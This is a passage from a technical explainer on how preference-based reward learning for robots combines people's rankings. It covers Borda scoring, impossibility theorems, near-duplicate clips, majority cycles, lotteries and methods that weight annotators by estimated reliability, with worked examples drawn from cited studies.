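There is a good argument for Borda scoring here. Everyone ranks the walk first or second, while two people would rather the robot stood still than sprinted, and counting head-to-head wins ignores this. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favours broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. It doesn't always overrule the majority. If four people had preferred the sprint and only one the walk, the sprint would have won by 12 points to 11.

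The argument against the Borda count is that the walk's victory depends on clips that nobody wants. If people saw only the sprint and the walk, the sprint would win 3–2 under any of these rules. Adding the shuffle, which all five consider worse than the walk, makes the Borda scores 7 for the walk, 6 for the sprint and 2 for the shuffle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) has the same pattern with colours. Three of five people prefer blue to red, but red wins 7 to 6 because green is on the list.

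This happens because Borda treats the number of clips someone ranks between two others as a measure of how strongly they prefer one to the other. The two cautious people put the shuffle and standing still between the walk and the sprint, so their preference for the walk counts three times as much as the other group's preference for the sprint. They may well feel that strongly, but their preference would have counted a third as much if the shuffle and standing still had not been among the clips.

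Borda also rewards tactical voting. The sprint's three supporters could agree to rank the walk third or last and split the freed points between the shuffle and standing still. The sprint would then win with 9 points, against 8 each for the walk and the shuffle. Halpern and colleagues mention another old criticism, that the method favours bland options over distinctive ones. That may not matter for a gait, but it could for a social robot's expressive gestures.

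No rule avoids every problem of this kind. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies two impossibility theorems to people voting on trajectories. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet all three of these conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it decides between two options using only people's preferences between those two, and it does not make one person a dictator. Borda fails the second, as the shuffle showed. Amartya Sen proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give each of two people the final say over some choice of their own, such as how the robot moves in that person's room.

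The Borda count seems a reasonable default for a robot that many people share if the clips cover a wide range of behaviour, because a clip's average position in the rankings is then meaningful. If the selection of clips is narrow or accidental, head-to-head results are easier to defend.

### Near-copies shift the scores

The selection can go wrong because some clips look alike. Suppose the robot's software adds seven more recordings of the sprint, so similar to the first that people split evenly between them. Each sprint wins half the votes against the seven others and 60 per cent against the other three clips, for a total of 5.3. The walk wins 40 per cent against each of the eight sprints and all the votes against the other two clips, for a total of 5.2. The sprint now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind, because each added copy raises the original sprint's total by 0.5 and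 the walk's by only 0.4.

Language models produce such copies by paraphrasing the same answer. Robots probably produce them too, because a policy that has converged on a gait will repeat it across clips. A Bradley–Terry reward could then depend on how often the robot showed each behaviour.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose a repair, described by Halpern and colleagues, that weights each clip by its uniqueness. A clip's weight is the share of the space of all possible behaviours that lies closer to it than to any other clip, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two clips' weights. If the eight sprints together cover a quarter of the space, they have as much influence as the single sprint had before, and the walk wins again. With a penalty on large scores, the method guarantees that adding a near-copy barely changes the rewards, provided that people's preferences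 change gradually with distance.

The engineer has to define that distance, which is awkward to do for robot behaviour. Two recordings can match in every joint angle until the last half-second, when one robot falls over. The distance between them would be tiny if it were based on average joint angles, even though people wouldn't consider the two recordings nearly identical.

Instant-runoff voting can also help, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses it for a language model. The rule repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice, so supporters of several similar options end up backing one of them. With our five people, it picks the sprint, which a majority rank first.

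### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one clip to another, the preferred clip always has the higher Borda score. A Bradley–Terry fit with free scores therefore respects unanimity. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee does not hold when the reward has to be a weighted sum of features, as in many of the robot systems described earlier. The guarantee fails even if each person's preferences fit such a sum perfectly.

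Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the cause with an example that needs only one annotator. To add numbers, suppose the annotator gives speed a weight of 0.2 and smoothness a weight of 1, and compares three clips whose features are measured relative to a reference gait. The engineer keeps the learned weights small by requiring their squares to add up to no more than 1.

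| Clip | Speed | Smoothness | Her value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Slightly smoother | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She prefers the slightly smoother clip to the reference, but the fitted reward ranks the reference higher. The best fit gives speed a weight of almost 1 and smoothness about 0.06. Two of her three comparisons involve the faster clip, where the difference in speed is large, so a high weight on speed reduces the loss most. The other two clips differ so little that ranking them wrongly barely increases the loss.

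With several annotators, disagreement limits the weights even if nobody imposes the limit. Large weights produce confident predictions, and a confident prediction on a disputed pair incurs a heavy loss from the annotators who chose the other clip. The proof by Ge and colleagues uses two groups of annotators and six clips. The groups rank three of the clips in opposite orders, and these disputes largely determine the weights. The other three clips are near-copies of the first three, and everyone prefers one of the copies to its original. That copy and its original differ too little to affect the weights much, so the fitted model ranks them incorrectly. The result holds for a broad family of losses, including Bradley–Terry.

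These theorems also apply to trajectories when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The total reward for a clip is then the same weighted sum applied to the clip's total features, so each clip is just another item with a list of features. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the problem can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks that have one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. But they tailored the items to each kind of model, so their proofs don't show that the problem is common.

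Ge and colleagues proved that fitting majority labels reproduces the majority order if one exists and a weighted sum can express it. But any rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote can still reverse a unanimous preference, because it treats a 5–0 vote the same as a 3–2 vote.

They therefore propose a rule called "leximax Copeland subject to PO", where PO stands for Pareto optimality, meaning respect for unanimous preferences. The rule gives first place to the clip with the most head-to-head wins among those that some set of weights could put first without reversing a unanimous preference. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on down the list. The calculation is manageable because standard software can quickly check whether suitable weights exist. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) sets up the requirements as a linear program, so that every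 solution respects both unanimous preferences and a consistent majority order. A stricter version also guarantees that a majority winner comes first.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary fit but change the data. They rescale each comparison so that the difference between the two items' features has the same length. They also assume that the comparisons evenly cover every possible mixture of feature differences. Under these conditions, if at least two people have different weights, a linear reward never reverses a unanimous preference, though it can still overrule a majority. An engineer could easily rescale comparisons of robot clips. Even coverage would be much harder to achieve, because annotators can only compare behaviour the robot can show them.

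### Majorities that go round in a circle

Sometimes there is no majority order to respect. Suppose three people rank three of the gaits like this:

| | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | A (sprint) | B (walk) | C (shuffle) |
| Second person | B (walk) | C (shuffle) | A (sprint) |
| Third person | C (shuffle) | A (sprint) | B (walk) |

The sprint beats the walk by two votes to one, the walk beats the shuffle by two to one, and the shuffle beats the sprint by two to one. The majorities form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

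No set of scores can reproduce these two-thirds majorities. Under Bradley–Terry, a two-thirds chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The sprint would have to score 0.69 more than the walk and the walk 0.69 more than the shuffle, which would put the sprint 1.39 above the shuffle. But the shuffle would also have to score 0.69 more than the sprint. The best fit gives all three clips the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. The Borda and Copeland scores are tied as well, so small chance differences in the data or the fitting would decide which gait the robot learns.

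A more detailed reward model can't fix this either. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the avoidable part of the loss into two. One part comes from features too coarse to tell some items apart, and the other from cycles that no score can express. Features that didn't distinguish the robot's sprint from its shuffle would hide the cycle, but the model would then wrongly treat those two gaits as equal. Better features reduce the first part of the loss and can increase the second. In tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest with a medium number of features.

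It is an open question how common cycles are in judgements of robot behaviour. The economist Duncan Black showed that they cannot occur if people differ only in how fast they want the robot to go, and like a clip less the further its speed is from their favourite. Cycles can occur when people disagree about several qualities at once.

### Choosing by lottery

One response to a cycle is to choose among behaviours at random instead of looking for a single best one. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other lottery would beat it on average in majority votes. For the three people above, it gives each gait a one-third chance. Always sprinting would not be a maximal lottery, because always shuffling would beat it by two votes to one.

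Nash learning from human feedback uses the same idea to train a policy. It fits a model that predicts which of two outputs people will prefer, without scoring either output individually. The policy plays a game against other policies and gets a higher payoff the more often people would prefer its output. Training usually approaches the game's solution by having the policy compete against versions of itself. Researchers developed the lottery guarantees with language models in mind, but the game only needs pairs of outputs to compare, and these could be trajectories. A robot would have to draw from its lottery once per run, because switching between sprinting and shuffling mid-stride would probably make it fall.

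Maximal lotteries give all the probability to the majority winner when there is one, so for our original five people the robot would always sprint. Exact copies of an option don't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to how sharply ordinary reward learning and Nash learning respond to small majorities. If 50.1 per cent of people prefer one of two options, both methods will choose it every time, and a shift of 0.2 percentage points reverses the outcome. Language-model training usually softens this with a penalty for moving far from the original model, so an option with a slightly higher score becomes only slightly more likely. A robot trained purely to maximise its return has no such penalty.

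Kim, Zhang and colleagues propose making each option's probability roughly proportional to the share of people who rank it first. Doing this exactly is called random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to picking a person at random and following their first choice. For the five people, the robot would sprint in 60 per cent of runs and walk in 40 per cent. The method limits how much a group can gain by voting tactically, but it ignores how people rank the other options. The two cautious people would get their least favourite gait in most runs, although everyone finds the walk acceptable. Kim, Zhang and colleagues also provide a setting that gradually moves the policy towards the majority winner.

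The software needs the share of people who rank each option first, but pairwise data isn't always enough to work this out. In the earlier example of two equal groups with opposite rankings, nobody ranks the walk first, but the pairwise results are the same as if a third of people did. The method therefore works out the range of shares that could have produced the data. For the original gaits, only one set of shares is possible. At most 60 per cent can rank the sprint first, since only 60 per cent prefer it to the walk. At most 40 per cent can rank the walk first, and nobody can rank the shuffle or standing still first. These limits add up to exactly 100 per cent, so the shares must be 60 per cent for the sprint and 40 per cent for the walk. If annotators give full rankings, the software can count the first places directly.

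Another option is to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group, as methods such as MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, aim to do. For example, we can treat the points 3, 2, 1 and 0 as the benefit each person gets from a gait. If the robot sprints with probability $q$ and otherwise walks, the three sprint supporters average $2+q$ points and the other two average $3-3q$. The lower of the two averages is highest at $q=0.25$, where both groups get 2.25.

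| Approach | What the robot does for the five people |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on pooled pairs | Always walks |
| Majority labels | Always sprints |
| Maximal lottery | Always sprints |
| Random dictatorship | Sprints in 60% of runs, walks in 40% |
| Worst-off group | Sprints in 25% of runs, walks in 75% |

The worst-off approach protects minorities best, but it needs more information than the others. The engineer has to know who belongs to which group and compare benefits between groups, which rankings don't allow without an assumption like the points used here. The approach also ignores group size, so a single person with unusual tastes would have as much influence as a thousand people who agree, if the engineer treated that person as a group.

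### Keeping several rewards

Votes don't need to be combined when each person can have their own robot, or at least their own policy. An exoskeleton, for example, can walk differently for each wearer. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, point out that a separate policy for each person is often impractical. Each user supplies few labels, and these contain mistakes. Safety testing is another obstacle, since the US regulator requires software validation and clinical evaluation for powered leg exoskeletons intended for medical use.

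PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering) learns a small number of policies, and the engineer chooses how many. Users label short clips as good or bad. A network first learns to describe the robot's movements from the recordings alone, so mistakes in the labels can't distort the description. The software then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's labels and refitting each reward model to its group's labels. The refitting also gives a small weight to labels from users outside the group, which keeps a group with few members from fitting its reward to a handful of labels. Once the groups stop changing, the software trains one policy for each.

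Kim, Lee and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated robots, including HalfCheetah and Hopper, with clips of 50 steps. When labels were few and unreliable, its policies beat a single shared policy on all three measures of overall benefit to users. They also beat a separate policy for each user, presumably because similar users could make up for one another's missing labels. This is evidence from robotics that pooling everyone's judgements can reduce the benefit to users. But the labels were ratings rather than rankings, and the approach doesn't help when a group with different tastes has to share one robot.

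Other methods keep several rewards but produce a joint decision. Halpern and colleagues describe a small set of reward models, weighted so that their votes match the observed share of people who prefer each option. Two models would be enough for the gaits, one ranking the clips A, B, C, D with a weight of 60 per cent and the other ranking them B, C, D, A with a weight of 40 per cent. Freedman gives each annotator a personal reward model, built by mixing a few shared ones. Each time the system is used, a jury of these models ranks the candidate answers and an explicit voting rule picks the winner. People can inspect or replace the rule without retraining the reward models. The tests used a language model and simulated annotators, but a robot could in principle choose between planned movements by the same kind of vote.

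Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed a simpler method, distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each item instead of one number. With the same 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the sprint's average is 1.8 and the walk's is 2.4, but the sprint's scores are spread about three times as widely. An engineer can use the spread to make the robot cautious, for example by training it on a low percentile of each range, which would penalize the sprint heavily.

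But the spread of preferences is hard to estimate from pooled comparisons. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that one comparison per person can't distinguish a group that is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, whereas two per person can be enough under fairly mild conditions. A full ranking supplies several comparisons from the same person, as long as the software records who gave it.

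## When should some people's votes count for more?

Software that records who gave each judgement can estimate how reliable each person is and give the more reliable people's votes more weight. The rules described so far for combining votes count everyone equally, which makes sense when people want different things. But people also disagree because some of them make mistakes. An annotator may be tired, click at random to finish sooner, or mix up the two buttons. If everyone wants the same behaviour from the robot, equal votes let careless answers cancel out careful ones.

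### The best weights when error rates are known

Suppose that one clip in each pair is truly better, and that before anyone votes it is equally likely to be either. Each annotator picks the worse clip with a known probability $e$, and their errors are independent. The most probable answer is then the one whose supporters have the larger total weight, where each person's reliability weight is

$$w=\ln\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

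The formula comes from multiplying odds. Someone who is wrong 10 per cent of the time is nine times as likely to vote for the better clip as for the worse one, so her vote multiplies the odds in favour of her choice by 9. A vote from someone who is wrong 40 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives the two votes weights of 2.20 and 0.41.

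Suppose one careful annotator, who errs 10 per cent of the time, prefers clip A, and three careless ones, who each err 40 per cent of the time, prefer clip B. A majority vote would choose B, but the careful annotator's weight of 2.20 exceeds the other three's combined 1.22, and the chance that A is better is 73 per cent. Over many comparisons, a majority vote among these four people, with ties broken at random, would be wrong 24 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the weighted vote. Six careless annotators would all have to agree to outvote the careful one.

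An annotator who errs half the time is guessing and gets a weight of zero. One who errs 90 per cent of the time gets −2.20, so the software should count those votes in reverse, which makes them as useful as the careful annotator's.

This weighting is correct only if the annotators' errors are independent. If the three careless annotators watched a recording from the same misleading angle and always made the same mistakes, their three votes would contain no more information than one, and their total weight should be 0.41.

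### How agreement reveals accuracy

Engineers rarely know anyone's error rate, because measuring it would require the correct answers. But Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, showed how to estimate people's relative accuracy from their votes alone. Write each vote as +1 for the first clip and −1 for the second. The covariance of two annotators' votes measures how strongly they tend to vote together. If the first clip is the better one half the time and errors are independent, the covariance is

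$$\text{cov}(f_i,f_j)=(1-2e_i)(1-2e_j).$$

A person's edge over guessing is $1-2e$, which is 0.8 for the careful annotator and 0.2 for each careless one. The careful annotator's votes have a covariance of 0.16 with each careless annotator's, while any two careless annotators' votes have a covariance of 0.04. Her higher covariances show that she is the most accurate, even though she disagrees with the majority of the other three on 38 per cent of pairs. Her votes and those of any two others are enough to calculate her edge, since $0.16\times0.16/0.04=0.64$, which is the square of her edge.

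With real votes the covariances are only estimates, so the method finds the weights whose products best match all of them. These weights form the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix with its diagonal corrected. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one person's votes, which gives no information about accuracy, so Parisi and colleagues replace it with an estimate calculated from the other entries. Without this correction, the careful annotator's weight would be only 1.5 times that of a careless one, and three careless annotators would again outvote her.

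The resulting weights are proportional to each person's edge, which approximates the ideal logarithmic weights but gives the best annotators too little weight. Five careless people would outvote the careful one by 1.0 to 0.8, although under the ideal weights she would still win by 2.20 to 2.03. The covariances stay the same if every edge changes sign, so they don't show whether most annotators are accurate or inaccurate. The method therefore relies on the assumption that most annotators do better than guessing.

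An older approach, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979, starts by guessing the correct answers, usually by majority vote. It then estimates each person's error rate from those guesses, reweights the votes to improve the guesses, and repeats. It can settle on a poor solution if the first guesses are bad. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) run a related loop while an agent is learning, with simulated trainers who mark single actions as right or wrong. In their system, a trainer's approval multiplies the odds of an action by the same ratio, $(1-e)/e$.

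### Weighting the votes before the fit

Software can apply reliability weights at three points in training. It can combine the votes on each pair into one weighted label before fitting the reward model, include reliability in the formula it uses to fit the model, or train a separate reward model for each person and combine the models' predictions.

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, take the first approach. Every annotator compares the same pairs of clips. The software calculates the leading eigenvector $\hat v$ and gives pair $x_k$ the label

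$$\hat y_k=\text{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x_k)\,\hat v_i\Big),$$

where $M$ is the number of annotators and $f_i(x_k)$ is annotator $i$'s vote. If the weighted total is positive, the first clip wins. The reward model then trains on these labels in the usual way.

Chhan and colleagues used only simulated annotators. Each one sometimes erred by accident or when two clips were similar in value, and in some cases gave more weight to the end of a clip. Their error rates were mostly between 15 and 40 per cent, roughly the range that Brown and colleagues had found among people judging Atari games. Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 annotators for a two-legged walking task. In about 90 per cent of the crowds, the weighted vote produced fewer wrong labels than a majority vote. The improvement was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points at every crowd size, and larger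 when the annotators differed more in accuracy. In nearly all crowds, the weighted labels were also better than those of the best single annotator.

To see whether such small gains matter, the team trained simulated robots on labels from two crowds of 15. In the first crowd, weighting cut label errors by about 4 points. Robots trained on the weighted labels earned higher returns than those trained on majority labels in all three tasks, and in two tasks they came close to robots trained on error-free labels. In the second crowd, weighted and majority labels were about equally accurate, and the returns were closer. Chhan and colleagues think the benefit compounds, because a slightly better reward early on leads to better behaviour for the next round of questions. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two crowds, with ten runs per method and the two best and two worst runs left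 out.

The method also takes a lot of work, because 15 people have to watch the same two clips to produce one label. The experiments don't show whether those 15 answers would have been more useful if they had been spread over 15 different pairs of clips.

### Putting reliability into the formula

If software keeps each vote separate, people don't all have to answer the same questions. Crowd-BT, a 2013 model for ranking a fixed list of items, gives each annotator a probability $q$ of reporting the preference that the scores imply. If $p$ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, the chance that this annotator votes for A is

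$$q\,p+(1-q)(1-p).$$

With $p=0.88$ and $q=0.9$, the chance is 0.80. With $q=0.5$ it is always 0.5, so the annotator's votes have no effect on the scores.

One number per person may be too simple. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that deals with language models, notes that the same annotator may be highly reliable on some kinds of question and much less so on others. Deep Crowd-BT, which Zhang and Kashima (2021) introduced in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, instead estimates $q$ for each label. A small network bases the estimate on who gave the label, how other people answered the same question, and what the reward model currently predicts. The software first fits the reward model as if every label were correct, then alternates between improving the rewards and the reliability estimates. Because these estimates depend partly on the reward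 model's predictions, a correct label can look unreliable when the reward model is wrong.

Zhang and Kashima tested this on recordings of four Atari games with 2,500 synthetic annotators, who were right 70 per cent of the time on average. Each annotator answered at most 20 questions, and each question got up to ten answers. Deep Crowd-BT produced the best final policies in Seaquest and Enduro. In Breakout and Beam Rider, majority labels did about as well in the end but took longer. The simpler Crowd-BT did slightly better than Deep Crowd-BT in Breakout but clearly worse in Seaquest. With three repetitions per game, it is hard to tell when estimating reliability for each label is worthwhile.

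There is also a limit to what a single label can reveal about itself. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a label that has a 50 per cent chance of having been flipped. Even if the software knows the true score gap $d$ between the two items, the best possible test for a flip is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

An honest annotator picks the lower-scoring item 27 per cent of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 5 per cent of the time when they differ by 3. The software can therefore catch mistakes on easy comparisons but not on close ones.

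Luo and colleagues trained a language model on about 20,000 comparisons after deliberately flipping 10 to 30 per cent of the labels. Their method flagged about 30 per cent of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13 per cent of the correct ones. A reward model used as the judge preferred the trained model's answers 53 to 55 per cent of the time over those of a standard model trained on unflipped labels. But a rival method did equally well even though it corrected flipped labels no more often than chance would, so the improvement may not have come from finding the wrong labels.

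### Counting reversed votes backwards

TriTrust-PBRL gives each annotator one number that can be negative. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, model the chance that annotator $k$ prefers clip A to clip B as

$$P_k(A\succ B)=\text{logistic}\big(\alpha_k\,[R(A)-R(B)]\big),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the annotator's trust value. If A scores 2 more than B, a trust of 1 gives an 88 per cent chance of a vote for A, a trust of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a trust of −1 gives 12 per cent. When the trust is negative, a vote for B counts as evidence that A is better.

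This formula and Crowd-BT describe different kinds of mistake. If the score gap is 5, an annotator with a trust of 0.5 picks the better clip 92 per cent of the time, because a gap that large is hard to miss. A Crowd-BT annotator with a reliability of 0.7 picks it only 70 per cent of the time. This formula suits people who struggle with close calls, while Crowd-BT suits people who click carelessly whatever they are watching.

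The software learns the rewards and the trust values together. An annotator's trust value rises when their vote agrees with the current rewards and falls when it contradicts them, and it changes more when the score gap between the compared behaviours is large. Random votes move the trust value towards zero on average.

The formula depends only on the product of trust and score gap, so reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. One solution rewards walking and gives the saboteur negative trust, while the other rewards falling over and gives everyone else negative trust. Both fit the votes equally well, so collecting more votes would not settle which is correct.

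Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with a reward of zero for everything and equal positive trust in everyone, so the first update is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with equal votes. The larger group therefore sets the direction of the reward, and the trust values then diverge based on that direction. The team first tested this without a robot, using synthetic annotators whose votes were reliable, random or reversed. The table shows how often the learned reward had the correct direction in 200 runs.

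| Annotators | Reward starts at random | Reward starts at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

In the last row, the method with the zero start learned the opposite of the true reward every time. With ten annotators, it succeeded in about 99 per cent of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and was close to chance when the numbers were equal. Random voters made little difference. An annotator who reversed only some votes got a trust of zero or slightly more, approximately, so the software mostly ignored that annotator's votes.

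The team then trained simulated robots using labels from three reliable annotators and one whose preferences were reversed, with each annotator judging different pairs. They built TriTrust-PBRL on PEBBLE, a widely used method that treats all labels alike. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for training on the true reward. PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero, and the best rival method's was about half of TriTrust-PBRL's. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL earned a return of about 800, compared with at most 570 for the others. The advantage shrank when the fourth annotator chose at random instead.

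A reversed annotator can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, a crowd of two reliable, two random and one reversed annotator produced a return of 533. Replacing the reversed annotator with a third random one reduced the return to 263. The crowd with the reversed annotator did better in three of four such tests, each with five runs per crowd.

These results fairly test whether the method can undo consistent reversal, but they can't show how often it would be needed. All the annotators were synthetic, and the reversed annotator followed exactly the formula that TriTrust-PBRL assumes. The rival methods look for errors in individual labels, so they were not designed for this problem. A real person who mixed up the buttons would fit the pattern, as would a saboteur, but it is unclear how common either is.

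### Votes between reward models

The third approach keeps people's judgements separate until after the reward models are trained. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) tested it with data from 50 real people, who had watched agents learn three computer games (bowling, finding treasure, and hide and seek) and given continuous feedback with a slider. People's standards drifted during training, so the software compares only scores from the same five-second window. It turns these comparisons into preferences, treating small differences as ties, and then trains one reward model per person.

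In Pref-GUIDE Voting, all 50 models vote on each pair of clips. The average vote becomes a soft label, which is 0.8 if 40 models prefer the first clip and ten prefer the second. A final reward model trains on these labels. Every person's model has the same weight, regardless of how reliable that person is. A disputed pair pushes the two clips' scores apart less than a unanimous one does.

Soft labels produced better policies than majority labels in all three games. Pooling everyone's data into one model worked better than Pref-GUIDE Voting in bowling but worse in the two harder games, where Pref-GUIDE Voting also beat a reward hand-written by experts.

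The participants had also taken cognitive tests, which gave the study an outside measure of who might give better feedback. When each agent learned from one person's feedback, the agents trained by the 15 highest scorers did better than average. With voting, using all 50 people worked about as well as using only those 15. Averaging seems to have removed most of the noise without anyone deciding whose votes to trust. But Ji and Chen didn't test weighting votes by estimated reliability, which might have done better still. The games also have clear goals, so people probably disagreed mostly about how well the agent was doing rather than what it should do.

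Some methods weight the models themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) train several reward models on everyone's labels and, for each action, give more weight to the models that seem more confident about it. This made rewards steadier when synthetic annotators disagreed. Because no model belongs to a particular annotator, the weights measure a model's confidence, not an annotator's reliability.

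### Mistaken, or just outnumbered?

Nearly all methods that estimate people's reliability rely on how much they agree with each other. This works when every comparison has a correct answer and errors are independent, and it can even identify one expert among careless colleagues. But if people want different things, the same calculation measures how close each person is to the largest group.

The five people who judged the gaits show what can go wrong. They made no mistakes and disagreed only about the sprint, which three ranked first and the two cautious ones ranked last. The table shows the weights the eigenvector method would give them if the software shuffled the order of the clips in each pair.

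| Pairs the software asks about | Weight of each sprint supporter | Weight of each cautious person |
|---|---|---|
| Only pairs without the sprint | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All six pairs | 0.58 | 0 |
| Only pairs with the sprint | 0.45 | −0.45 |

Across all six pairs, the cautious people agree with the others half the time, so the software treats their votes as random. On the pairs that include the sprint, they always disagree, so the software reverses their votes and counts them for the sprint, the gait they like least. The sprint then wins by five votes to none. The weights change from row to row although each person's preferences stay the same.

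Chhan and colleagues found much the same pattern in a larger test with 15 synthetic annotators and the one-legged Hopper robot. Eleven annotators preferred whichever clip showed faster forward movement, and four preferred whichever showed a higher jump. Each answered correctly by its own standard. After 25,000 training steps, the robot tended either to move forward or to jump, and the two groups disagreed about many clips. Their weights split at about zero, with the annotators who preferred speed above and those who preferred height below. The usual formula for combining votes would therefore have counted the second group's votes for jumping as votes against it.

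After 100,000 steps, the weights no longer separated the two groups. By then the robot could run and jump at the same time, so clips that were better at one were usually better at the other, and the groups gave similar answers. Their goals still differed, and they would have disagreed again about a pair in which one clip showed a faster run and the other a higher jump.

This outcome depended on the team having trained the robot on the average of the two true rewards. A robot trained on labels that ignored or reversed the jumpers' votes might never have learned to jump. The disagreement could then have disappeared from the clips for the worse reason that none of them showed behaviour the minority liked.

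Chhan and colleagues see the split as useful. With 150 annotators, 110 for running and 40 for jumping, clustering software found the two groups from the early weights without the number of groups being specified. Combining votes separately within each group produced labels with no errors for the majority and an error rate of about 1 per cent for the minority. An engineer could then train a separate reward for each group, or balance the two. But the software would have to look for groups early, before the evidence disappears, and an engineer would still have to decide what a group with negative weights represents. Parisi and colleagues had studied the same mathematical pattern as the sign of a cartel, a group conspiring to push the result away from the truth, and a cartel's votes can look identical to those of an honest minority.

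Hosseini and colleagues warn that negative trust, which their method uses to invert an annotator's votes, is appropriate only when annotators share an underlying goal. Otherwise, inverting a dissenter's votes could override valid preferences. In a rating study or a safety review, that would be worse than ignoring the dissenter.

Experiments with real people's labels have not settled how much of the disagreement between labellers is error. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that none of the tested methods fitted crowdsourced labels well on simulated control tasks. It suggests this was because the crowd had several different sets of preferences, but careless answers could also have contributed.

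The largest test with human votes was on language models. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied a version of Dawid and Skene's method to 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. They assumed that each comparison has one hidden true preference, and gave less weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. For one model, this raised the win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent, and results also improved in most of their other tests.

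It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from knowing who was reliable. The method classed 29 per cent of the pairs as ties, compared with 12 per cent under equal votes, and dropped them, so it also removed many disputed questions. It also brought gains on a second dataset that had no record of who gave each answer, where the team treated all the first answers as one person's, all the second answers as another's, and so on. The lowest reliability scores in the main dataset mostly belonged to people who had answered very few questions, which is a reason not to exclude anyone because of a low score.

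Software needs evidence other than agreement with the group to tell error from minority opinion. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of which actions people want from a robot in everyday scenes, treats differences between participants as preferences and counts only inconsistent or accidental answers as noise. One way to measure inconsistency is to show people the same pair twice. If someone errs with probability $e$ each time, independently, the two answers will differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, which is 18 per cent for an annotator who errs 10 per cent of the time and 48 per cent for one who errs 40 per cent. The two cautious people would give the same answers twice and keep their full weight.

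The two behaviours in each repeated pair have to differ clearly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people sometimes answer without having any preference, and a careful annotator could easily give two different answers about the same pair of near-identical walks. Repeats also can't catch someone who has mixed up the buttons, since that person would be consistently wrong. A few check questions that everyone should answer the same way, such as comparing a steady walk with a fall, would catch most such cases. Weights based on repeats and check questions would require extra answers, but they wouldn't penalise anyone for unusual taste. Neither Crowd-PrefRL nor TriTrust-PBRL has been compared with such weights.

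## What information is lost between the ranking and the reward?

Repeated pairs and check questions show whether an annotator answers consistently, but even a consistent answer leaves a lot out. Suppose ten people share a building with a walking robot that has two gaits. Gait A is quick and noisy, and gait B is slower and quiet. On a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (ideal), six people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The other four work beside the corridor and value A at 0 and B at 1. The engineers, who don't know these numbers, ask each person which gait is better, and A wins by six votes to four.

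The average value of A is (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0)/10 = 0.36, and the average value of B is (6 × 0.5 + 4 × 1)/10 = 0.70. A robot that follows the vote and chooses A therefore gives people about half the benefit they would get from B. This calculation assumes that a value of 0.6 represents the same benefit for everyone, and that the average is the right goal. Both assumptions are open to dispute, but most of the theory relies on them.

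### What disappears at each stage

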